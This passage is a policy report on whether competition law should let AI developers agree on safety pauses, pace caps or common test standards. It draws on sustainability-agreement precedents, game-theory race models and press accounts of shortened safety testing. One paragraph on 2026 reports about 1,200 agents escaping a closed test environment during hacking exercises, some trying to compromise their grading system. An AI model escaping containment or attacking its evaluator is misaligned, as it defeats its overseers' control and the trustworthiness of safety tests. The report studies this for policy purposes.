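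This success is easy to overstate. ACM acknowledged that nobody could know what would have happened if it had approved the agreement, and that welfare might have improved faster or further. The supermarkets may also have followed the spirit of the plan despite the verdict, or used the plan as a focal point, a shared expectation that lets firms move in the same direction without a binding contract. The order of events makes this quite plausible. Poultry World's *Chicken of Tomorrow is here today* reports that Albert Heijn, the largest chain, surprised everyone by introducing its new chicken in May 2014, more than a year after the agreement and eight months before ACM rejected it. Albert Heijn moved first, but it could reasonably expect the others to follow, and they did, often with slightly higher requirements.

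The case still creates a problem for anyone who pleads a first-mover disadvantage. The supermarkets said that none of them would go first, but the largest did so before ACM had ruled. ACM inferred that they had enough reason to improve chicken welfare individually. An authority examining an AI agreement would look for similar evidence, and might find it in the developers' own announcements.

### Carbon storage and port machinery

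The argument for cooperation has been more successful where firms had to build something new. ACM's *Shell and TotalEnergies can collaborate in the storage of CO2* sets out the authority's June 2022 opinion on a plan to store carbon dioxide in empty gas fields under the North Sea. The plan required a large pipeline, a new method of storage and heavy investment before the service had an established market. Shell and TotalEnergies wanted to offer storage together and set a joint price for about the first 20 per cent of the pipeline's capacity. They would make no joint arrangements for the remaining 80 per cent, and other companies with empty gas fields could connect to the pipeline later.

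ACM concluded that neither company could have achieved the same result alone. It therefore tolerated a joint price between two competitors, which competition authorities normally treat as one of the worst restrictions. It attached importance to the freedom of the other 80 per cent. The restriction covered the launch and left the later, commercial phase to competition. This closely matches the European Commission's "initial phase", although the obstacle was the size of the investment rather than a copycat rival.

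The opinion was informal. Hirst (2022), in *Shell-Total CO2 storage plan fleshes out European antitrust debate on sustainability*, explained that it shielded the companies from Dutch sanctions if the regulators later found the cooperation problematic. It did not bind the European Commission or a court. AI developers could still learn from how the companies designed the restriction. They could specify what they needed to do together, how much of the market it would affect and when they would start competing again.

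The European Commission gave similar reassurance in July 2025, in its first informal guidance letter under a 2022 notice that lets firms ask about novel questions of competition law. APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group, wanted to work with other operators to buy battery-electric straddle carriers, the tall vehicles that move containers around a port, and to set minimum technical specifications for them. According to A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law*, operators had been reluctant to replace their diesel machines because the electric ones cost more upfront and one supplier's charging equipment did not work with another's vehicles. By pooling part of their future demand and standardising the chargers, the operators could give manufacturers more predictable orders and avoid buying incompatible equipment.

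Because the technology was young, an operator that moved first would pay more and risk owning the wrong chargers, while those that waited would buy from a more mature market. But the guidance is narrow. Electric & Hybrid Marine Technology's *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications* reports that it applies for five years, covers only the European Economic Area and rests mainly on information from APM Terminals. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025) emphasises that the project concerns purchasing and is open and voluntary. Buying equipment together is very different from agreeing to withhold products from customers, so citing the guidance as approval for an AI pause would be a mistake.

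The Dutch opinion and the Commission's letter helped firms introduce something sooner. The chicken agreement would also have introduced a better product, but by removing the cheaper one from almost the whole market. It would not have given buyers a benefit comparable to the lower electricity bills that helped justify the CECED agreement on washing machines.

### The British guidance

The United Kingdom has gone further than the EU in encouraging such cooperation, though only for the environment. In October 2023, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Green agreements guidance* to help competitors work together on environmental aims such as tackling climate change. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in its response to the draft that the CMA had said firms might need an agreement to overcome a first-mover disadvantage, or because they individually lacked the resources or capabilities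 to achieve the result. The second reason would fit the North Sea pipeline well.

DWF's *Green agreement guidance* (2023) reports that the CMA does not expect to take action against agreements that follow its principles. For climate agreements, the CMA has also relaxed the condition that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) explains that firms may count the climate benefits to all UK consumers, not just to those who buy the product.

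If an authority adopted a similar rule for catastrophic AI risk, developers could count the safety of the whole population as a benefit of their agreement, but they would still have to show that they needed the agreement to provide it. Oxera's *Green agreements* notes that the CMA also considers consumers' willingness to pay when it assesses indispensability, so even under the more generous British approach, firms cannot simply assume that none of them could act alone. British guidance also does not bind an authority applying Article 101.

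### The trap in willingness to pay

The more customers will pay for an improvement, the easier it is to show that they receive a fair share of the benefits, but the harder it is to show that an agreement is indispensable. Suppose an improvement costs EUR 1 per unit. If customers would pay EUR 1.20 for it, a firm can profitably introduce it alone, so an agreement may not be indispensable. If they would pay only EUR 0.80, no firm will introduce it alone, but an agreement that forces customers to buy it leaves them EUR 0.20 worse off, so they may not receive a fair share. The Chicken of Tomorrow came close to failing both conditions, because ACM found that shoppers valued the package at less than its cost while the market for more ambitious products was growing.

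Free-riding is one case in which the disadvantage of moving first could justify an agreement between rivals. Customers may be willing to pay enough for the product, but the pioneer may still fail to recover the cost of introducing it because rivals benefit from its spending without contributing.

The European Commission also considers collective benefits, which reach a wider section of society whether or not the individual buyer values them. Drivers who would not pay extra for cleaner fuel still breathe cleaner air if everyone uses it. The Commission will count such a benefit if the customers who bear the cost are part of the group that gains, or substantially overlap with it, and if their own share of the gain outweighs their loss. It contrasts the drivers with people who buy clothes made of sustainably grown cotton, because the benefits to soil and water stay where the cotton grows.

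A catastrophe caused by AI would probably be more like air pollution than like damage to distant cotton fields, because its victims would include people such as a European bank's employees and customers. But the Commission also warns that a substantial overlap between consumers and beneficiaries is less likely when a benefit is spread over a large section of society. The developers would have to estimate how much of the benefit reaches their European customers, and they cannot yet quantify the benefit as a whole.

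### The economists' objection

Several economists think that authorities should be much more sceptical of firms that offer to become greener together. Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel (2017), in *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?*, modelled firms that first decide how much to invest in sustainability and then compete on output or price. Consumers value sustainable products, so each firm invests partly to attract its rivals' customers. If the firms can coordinate their investments, that motive disappears, because a customer won from a partner adds nothing to their joint profit. They all invest less, and consumers end up worse off, with less sustainable products.

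In the same model, firms that coordinate their prices or output but still compete on sustainability invest more in it, because each extra customer is then more profitable. Under some conditions, even consumers can gain. Competition law, however, is more tolerant of joint standards than of joint prices. Schinkel and Spiegel's result undermines the assumption that an agreement on the intended benefit itself is harmless, though it is hardly a reason to legalise price fixing.

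In *Green Antitrust* (2021), Schinkel and Leonard Treuren turned this into a general case against relaxing the rules. They argued that firms allowed to restrict competition in return for sustainability have an incentive to offer as little of it as they can for the largest price increase they can get. The authority then has to judge and supervise environmental promises, which is outside its expertise, and the government gains an excuse for not legislating. The Chicken of Tomorrow, which offered only two fewer birds per square metre, fits this description well.

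Some empirical evidence also supports competition. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Philippe Aghion, Roland Bénabou and colleagues (2023) studied patents by more than 8,500 firms in the car industry across 41 countries. Firms whose customers cared more about the environment produced more clean innovation, and the effect was stronger where competition was stronger. In the accompanying model, firms develop greener products to differentiate themselves and escape price competition. An agreement that made all products equally green would remove this way of escaping price competition.

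These results all assume that consumers care about the improvement. Competition gives people more of what they are willing to pay for, so it does little where they are unwilling to pay because the benefit goes to strangers or future generations. The objection also does not show that a binding minimum must reduce investment. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, the firms choose the level and set it low. An authority can instead reject an agreement unless the firms show that its minimum is clearly above what each would have done alone. The authority must then estimate what they would have done, which is difficult, as ACM discovered.

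### When other people's choices matter

A more direct reply comes from Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas (2023), in *Firm Competition and Cooperation with Norm-Based Preferences for Sustainability*. They assume that people care what others buy. At equal prices, a consumer in their model values the sustainable version of a product more than the ordinary one by

z + γŜ

where z is the extra value of the sustainable product itself, Ŝ is the share of all purchases that the consumer expects to be sustainable, and γ is the strength of the social norm.

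This can produce a first-mover disadvantage. Suppose z is 40 cents, γ is EUR 1 and the sustainable version costs an extra 90 cents. If consumers expect only a tenth of purchases to be sustainable, they will pay 50 cents more, which is too little to cover a pioneer's extra cost. If they expect nine-tenths, they will pay EUR 1.30 more, which is enough. This offers another way out of the trap, because consumers may be willing to pay much more once everyone has switched than they were before the agreement.

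Inderst and colleagues found signs of such a norm in ACM's chicken survey, which told participants whether many or few other consumers chose each option. People were willing to pay markedly less for the less sustainable chicken if they thought few others still bought it. This is an odd benefit for a supermarket to claim, since part of it consists of making people feel worse about the cheaper product.

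In the model by Inderst and colleagues, allowing rivals to coordinate can either help or prevent the introduction of a sustainable product. Where firms barely compete with one another and the product would bring in many new customers, they use permission to coordinate to introduce it together. Where they compete intensely and the market cannot grow much, each might switch for fear of being left with the product that people have come to disapprove of. Both would then pay for the change without gaining many customers, so they agree not to switch if the law lets them talk. The economists advise particular caution when the firms involved cover much of the market. The first-mover disadvantage disappears if the social norm is removed from the model, because the first firm to switch then always gains more than the second.

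Such norms may have little influence on sales of AI models. A shopper may be ashamed to buy cheap chicken, but a company that buys access to a model through a contract is more likely to ask about its price and reliability. Regulators, insurers or the company's own employees might still make it embarrassing to use a notoriously unsafe model. Developers would need to show that such norms affect purchases of AI models in particular.

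### Which problem do AI developers have?

AI developers can point to all three problems, but each would justify a different agreement.

Free-riding is plausible for safety research. If a developer spends heavily on a method for detecting that a model is deceiving its users and then publishes it, every rival can use the method without paying for its development. This differs somewhat from the Commission's example, because the footnote is about spending that creates demand. A closer parallel would be a developer that teaches banks and hospitals to ask for independently tested models, and whose rivals sell them such models a year later. In either case the remedy is to share the cost or the findings. An information exchange or a joint research project might do that, and neither requires anyone to delay a release. Free-riding can also be a weak excuse, because a developer that publishes its methods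 anyway has decided that the reputation or the public benefit is worth the expense.

Catastrophic risk is mainly an externality. Customers have little reason to pay for precautions that mostly protect other people, and the developer would also bear only part of the damage, so the economists' faith in competition is less justified here than it is for everyday reliability. This supports a common test standard that removes the most dangerous products from the market more than it supports a pace cap, which delays safe and unsafe models alike. The "initial phase" would also be a poor description, because the externality lasts as long as the danger does. The Commission notes that public policy and regulation often deal with externalities, and it would probably expect a lasting solution to come from them.

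The fear of losing the lead is the argument closest to what developers say. When Amodei writes of making time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage, he is concerned about what happens to a company that waits while others carry on, rather than about rivals copying Anthropic's research or customers undervaluing it. In an ordinary market, a company that waits loses some sales and can win them back with its next product. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody can close it, and a cautious developer would have far more to lose than a supermarket that charges more for chicken. The argument could support a conditional pause and perhaps a pace cap, since both keep competitors in step. None of the authorities in these cases has accepted it.

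The argument is also incomplete on its own. Which company is ahead makes no difference to customers or the public unless it affects their safety, and a rule that protects each developer from being overtaken mainly benefits the developers. The race concerns the public only in combination with the externality, when developers sacrifice precautions that protect other people in order to stay ahead. Developers would then have to prove both that customers will not pay for these precautions and that the fear of being overtaken stops each developer from taking them alone.

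## Do models of a technology race show that developers cannot be safe alone?

Since at least 2013, researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model the fear of being overtaken. They work out when a developer will drop a precaution it would otherwise take, which depends heavily on how badly a disaster would hurt the developer itself.

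### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose once whether to be careful or fast. They compete for a prize of 10 (all numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies). If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the careful one gets 2. The probability of a disaster is zero if both are careful, 25 per cent if one is fast and 35 per cent if both are. If a disaster happens, each developer loses L, whoever caused it.

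A developer that is fast while its rival is careful can therefore expect 8 − 0.25L, and the careful rival can expect 2 − 0.25L. If both are fast, each can expect 5 − 0.35L.

| Loss in a disaster (L) | Both careful | Fast, rival careful | Careful, rival fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| 40 | 5 | −2 | −8 | −9 |

If L is 8, each developer does better by being fast, whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 2.2 instead of 0 against a fast one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both choose to be fast and get 2.2 each, although they would get 5 each if both were careful.

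If L is 20, a developer's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival is careful, the developer earns 5 by being careful and 3 by being fast. If the rival is fast, the developer loses 3 by being careful and 2 by being fast. So each developer wants to be careful if the other is, but both may still end up fast because neither trusts the other to be careful. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

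The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when L reaches 12. Once L reaches 30, a developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does. When L is 40, for example, this is true even against a fast rival.

L is only the developer's own loss from a disaster, so the harm to the public could be a thousand times greater without changing any number in the table.

### What each game would justify

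In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful is worthless unless it can be enforced, because each developer would gain by breaking it. With L at 8, a penalty of more than 1 for being fast makes care a developer's best choice if its rival is careful, and a penalty of more than 2.2 makes care its best choice whatever its rival does. Either a contract or a statute could impose such a penalty.

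In the assurance game, credible information about a rival can be enough to make a developer careful. With L at 20, a developer should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival is careful exceeds one in three. Reports from independent evaluators might easily provide that much confidence, and an authority could then reject a pause backed by penalties as stricter than necessary. But if L is only 13, the developer must be about 87 per cent sure. A public pledge would hardly make it that confident, so the information would have to come from someone able to verify it.

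Where care always pays, the developers need no agreement. Any restriction they agreed on would fail the indispensability condition.

The case for penalties is weaker if the game is repeated. Suppose the developers with L at 8 play every year, and if one is ever fast, the other is fast in every later year. A developer that is fast first gains 1 that year (6 instead of 5) and loses 2.8 in every later year (2.2 instead of 5). It therefore stays careful if it values each year at more than about 26 per cent of the year before. EU competition law allows a firm to respond independently to what it sees its rivals do, so developers can deter each other in this way without a contract. This deterrence fails if a disaster or an unbeatable lead could end the game before a developer can retaliate.

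A prisoner's dilemma also does not justify an agreement by itself. Two firms in a price war would both earn more if both kept their prices high, and a cartel lets them do so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a price war is also a collective action problem, meaning that all the firms would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Yet the price war mostly benefits consumers. A prisoner's dilemma can explain why developers want an agreement, but they still have to show that the public would want it too.

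### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later work on AI races regularly cites, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

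A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners on safety.

The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Take the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and that win has now become riskier, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal at

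s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everybody's. With μ at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
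| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity always raises the risk in this model, and extra teams usually do. Extra teams lower it when the race depends mostly on skill and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in such a race, and a weak team seldom beats four others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but mergers would raise a competition-law problem of their own.

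*Racing to the Precipice* also reports the more surprising result that the risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. This is compatible with the game of assurance, where information makes care possible, because in that game a developer learns whether its rival is careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* it learns how capable its rival is, and a leader that discovers a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. An information exchange should therefore cover accidents and safeguards but not progress. Competition law would impose much the same limit for different reasons.

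The model also shows when a developer can be safe alone. If all developers know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 produces 30 per cent safety. A leader that is further ahead than e takes every precaution without any agreement. A pace cap that let the others catch up and then expired might therefore leave the leader with less room for caution than before.

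The model assumes a race with one finish line, no customers and no regulator. It also assumes that a disaster is the worst possible outcome for every team, so it leaves out the externality.

### When the careless win

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever does well, rather than calculate an equilibrium. A safe developer spends resources on precautions and advances at normal speed. An unsafe one skips them and advances s times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

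Suppose the finish is near and the prize far exceeds any income along the way. If everyone is unsafe, they finish s times sooner but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. They would be better off if all were safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, in other words when

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour needs a much higher risk to spread by itself. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, or a quarter on average if it meets both equally often. An unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, or three-quarters on average, multiplied by s(1 − p). Safety therefore wins only if

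p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent.

- **Below 33 per cent**, developers take risks and are better off for it. Forcing them to be safe would reduce their welfare.
- **Between 33 and 78 per cent**, they would be better off if all were safe, but carelessness spreads. Only here does regulation help.
- **Above 78 per cent**, safe behaviour prevails without help.

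If the end of the race is far off, income earned during the race matters more than the final prize, and developers that are always safe or that copy their rivals tend to displace the others. An authority would therefore have to ask how soon the race will end. Developers who claim that recursive self-improvement will soon decide the race have a better argument for a binding agreement than developers who expect to sell successive models to the same customers for decades.

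The lower boundary should not reassure anyone outside the industry, because "welfare" in Han and colleagues' model is the average payoff of the developers. They found the same boundaries when a setback also harms the other racers, but that still leaves out harm to anyone who isn't a developer. The model could therefore rate a technology as excellent because every developer gains from it, even if it is terrible for everyone else.

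Han and several co-authors later proposed a less blunt remedy in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). Developers could choose to commit to safe behaviour and would face sanctions if they broke their commitments. This is the formal model closest to a joint commitment. In the two-developer game, if L is 8 for both developers, each would sign such a commitment provided the other did, because both would get 5 instead of 2.2. If L is 40 for one and 8 for the other, the more worried developer is careful in any case, and the less worried one is fast and gets 6. Signing would reduce that to 5, so the developer whose signature matters most has a reason to refuse.

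### Changing the game

Askell and colleagues, all of whom were then at OpenAI, asked what makes it rational for developers to cooperate. They identified five factors:

- how likely each thinks it is that the other will cooperate;
- how much each gains if both do;
- how little each loses by being the only one;
- how little each gains by exploiting the other's caution;
- how bad it is for both if neither cooperates.

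An agreement is only one way of changing these factors. In the two-developer game with L at 8, suppose some customers refuse to buy from a careless company, so that a lone fast developer gets 6.5 of the market instead of 8 and the careful one gets 3.5. Being fast against a careful rival is now worth 4.5, less than the 5 a developer gets when both are careful. The customers' refusal has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game of assurance without any agreement between the developers.

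Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on others, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, which also limits L however large the disaster.

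They left open their own premise, that AI development would become a collective action problem. Being first may not be worth much if a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and there may be no finishing line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. They therefore described their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios". They also stressed that companies can cooperate on safety while competing in research and development, for example under a common test standard.

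### Races between states

Much of the recent theory is about races between countries, including work by Robert Trager and several co-authors on safety and performance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites two of their papers among models of how uncertainty, information and rivalry can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

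Better safety technology can make a race more dangerous. In the two-developer game with L at 20, neither developer gains by being fast while the other is careful. Suppose a discovery halves the probability of disaster, to 12.5 per cent if one is fast and 17.5 per cent if both are. A lone fast developer can then expect 5.5, more than the 5 it gets when both are careful, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers choose to be fast, and the risk, which was zero while they trusted each other to be careful, rises to 17.5 per cent. An agreement to share safety research might therefore need a commitment to use it for safety rather than speed.

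*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing towards superintelligence and a moratorium. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which costs both countries C. Winning safely is worth 1. For illustration, this report assumes that the loser gets nothing and that racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. The paper's formula then produces the same three games. If C is below 1.5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If C is between 1.5 and 7.5, each prefers a moratorium only if the other chooses one too. If C is above 7.5, each prefers a moratorium whatever the other does.

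*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the view that a race to artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as a human across most tasks) is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is not in a participant's own interest, because it increases various risks and makes opponents more likely to race.

These arguments are more persuasive for countries than for companies. A government that causes a catastrophe may lose its population, whereas shareholders can lose only what they invested. A company's managers may fear for their lives and families, but a competition authority would want to know how much that fear affects the company's decisions.

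The label also depends on the decision being modelled. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, developers might need a binding contract to slow down but only reliable information to test properly. But the classification is part of the benchmark's design and is not based on how developers behave.

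### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of the race with money at stake. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338. Each participant played one of two companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either safe development, which advanced their company one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

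Unsafe choices created a risk for the winner only. A winner who had always been unsafe faced the maximum risk of losing everything, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the payoffs again produce the three games, depending on the maximum risk. Below about 13 per cent, both players do better if both are unsafe. From there to 51.5 per cent they face a prisoner's dilemma, and from 51.5 to 92.1 per cent an assurance game. The 60 and 90 per cent groups were therefore both playing an assurance game, in which mutual safety is stable. They still chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the low-risk group. Players could see each other's past moves but could not make promises.

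This may be the most useful result for developers, because it suggests that people can fail to reach the better outcome even when it is stable. A real agreement might help them reach it without much binding force, but the experiment did not test whether a non-binding promise would have been enough.

The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Players took about as many risks at 90 per cent as at 60, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after the first participants did not behave as the model had predicted.

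Their main conclusions come from unplanned analyses. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. After a round in which both players chose safely, those further ahead tended to take fewer risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The paper's title emphasises falling behind more than this result supports. The evidence for the influence of the rival's last move is much stronger, though the researchers warn against interpreting it as causal.

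A more basic limitation for a competition authority is that every participant in the experiment had a rival. The experiment varied the risk but not the competition, so nobody knows how often the same people would have chosen unsafe development without a rival. The loser also escaped all danger, so at the highest risk a participant could do better by deliberately staying slightly behind. Staying behind would not protect a developer from a catastrophe that hits everyone.

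One of their theoretical results bears on the claim that developers can act alone. When players may also copy their rival's last move, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can be unsafe once, gain half a step, behave safely from then on and win at almost no risk. At the 90 per cent risk level, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. In this model, caution can survive if it is conditional on the rival's behaviour, which requires only that each player can see what the other did.

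### Language models in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of choices that were unsafe was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human players' 56 per cent. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

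Such simulations are not evidence about companies, and a developer that submitted one to an authority would be showing only how a model responded to a prompt. When Pham and colleagues tested whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. Its share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same rules. The researchers limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

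### What a model can prove

These models prove that, under certain assumptions, sensible developers who would all prefer to be careful can end up careless. An authority would therefore be wrong to dismiss the first-mover argument as impossible. But in other cases in the same models, each developer is careful on its own, and an authority cannot determine from the models which case describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

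Legal writing can obscure this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites Askell and colleagues on the risk of a race to the bottom and Armstrong and colleagues on the danger of enmity between teams. Both are reasonable references for a risk that lawmakers should consider, but they would be poor evidence under Article 101(3), where the developers have to prove that the risk is real in their own market.

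To identify which game developers are playing, an authority would need to know how much business a developer loses by waiting, how much danger its haste adds, how much of the damage it would bear itself and what it believes about its rivals. The answers could differ between developers and safety measures. A company may lose almost nothing by testing for a week but lose its lead if it pauses for six months.

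The more developers fear a disaster, the higher L is, and the less they need a contract to make them careful. A chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone, but that the company would carry on unless its rivals signed, has to explain why. He might answer that the danger will exist anyway if a rival builds the model, so stopping alone would sacrifice the company and save nobody. That answer is coherent, and it describes the position of a careful developer facing a fast one in the two-developer game with L at 20. But it depends on distrust of the rival. If reliable information about the rival would remove that distrust, an authority would expect the developers to try obtaining it first, as a milder measure than an agreement.

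## Has competition made AI developers cut safety work?

Only evidence from the industry can show whether such a race is under way. An authority would have to establish that developers did less safety work than they otherwise would have, and that they did so because of pressure from rivals. A few well-documented cases support the first point. The evidence for the second comes mostly from anonymous employees and concerns how long tests lasted and when a company published its results, not whether it should have built the model.

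### Shortened testing in 2024 and 2025

The most detailed accounts concern OpenAI, though they are old by the industry's standards. The company launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners.

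That account shows haste but does not explain it. *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, a 2024 Wall Street Journal article, reports that executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI launched it on 13 May, the day before the conference opened. According to the same article, a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The safety assessment that OpenAI published in August rated persuasion a medium risk, and OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models with that rating. With more time, OpenAI might therefore have assessed the model better and still released it.

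This is the public case that most closely links a shortened test to a rival. It would still justify only a modest agreement, because the testers lacked time, and a common test standard with a minimum testing period would have given them that time. Neither newspaper suggested that OpenAI would have stopped developing the model if Google had not existed.

A year later the Financial Times, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), reported that staff and outside testers had days for assessments that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a later and more capable model. The newspaper's sources blamed the pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

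Both explanations could be true. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a shorter test is not necessarily worse. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. If testers find such capabilities by becoming familiar with a model, automation would not make up for the lost time. An authority could not tell from the number of days alone what the testers had stopped doing, so it would have to ask.

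### Late reports and early releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. In TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Tulsee Doshi, a Google product head, explained that the model was still experimental and had already been tested for safety. She also said Google was launching models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry. This is a rare public statement by a named manager that links the pace of releases to competition. It is weaker evidence that competition reduced safety work, because the late document kept outsiders from checking that work for about three weeks but does not show that Google skipped it.

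In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google released a strong new model. The Verge's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* (2025) reported that OpenAI had brought forward the release of its own next model in response. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, denied that the code red was the reason for the release date. Even if The Verge was right, the early release was a safety cut only if the lost weeks had been meant for safety work. A company can also release a model early by giving up improvements to its speed or style.

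Competition does not always make safety documents late. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a safety report that the blogger Zvi called robust in *AI #190*. In November, Zvi noted in *AI #195*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models within a short time of one another, around the day Anthropic's shares began trading. If competition reliably kept developers from producing safety documents, it should have done so then, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models had a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. A document published on time can still describe rushed tests. Legal deadlines may also have done more than developers' principles or customer pressure to prevent delays.

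### The less specific record of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face began during a test. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI was running hacking exercises when about 1,200 agents escaped from their closed environment, and some tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Better containment would have helped, but a longer test of the same kind might have given the agents more time. Holland & Knight's account does not establish whether OpenAI built the environment carelessly because it was in a hurry, and a competition authority could not presume that it did.

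Not every setback for safety staff can be attributed to competition, either. In October Zvi reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers without giving a good explanation. He considers the safety culture of the leading developers broken. But the dismissals might have resulted from commercial pressure, a breach of confidentiality or a quarrel with a manager, so they are not evidence about competition unless the reason is known.

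The companies refer to rivals more openly in their written policies. Four leading developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some of them cite what competitors do.

Holland & Knight summarise Amodei's complaint as that safety research and testing are not keeping pace with capabilities. A developer can fall behind in this sense without cutting safety work. If it doubles its safety staff while its models become four times as capable, it may still be less safe than before. The choice of remedy depends on why the developer has fallen behind. One that has cut its tests could restore them under a common test standard, but one whose safety research is already advancing as fast as the science allows might need more time. A conditional pause begins to look necessary only in the second case.

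### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have tried to score developers' safety work instead of relying on anecdotes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies using 37 indicators. The institute collected public documents, test results and questionnaire answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights for the indicators and giving written reasons. The institute averaged their grades on the US scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

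The grades below are from the Future of Life Institute's summary. The six areas include "current harms" and "existential safety". Existential safety concerns the control of extremely capable AI.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
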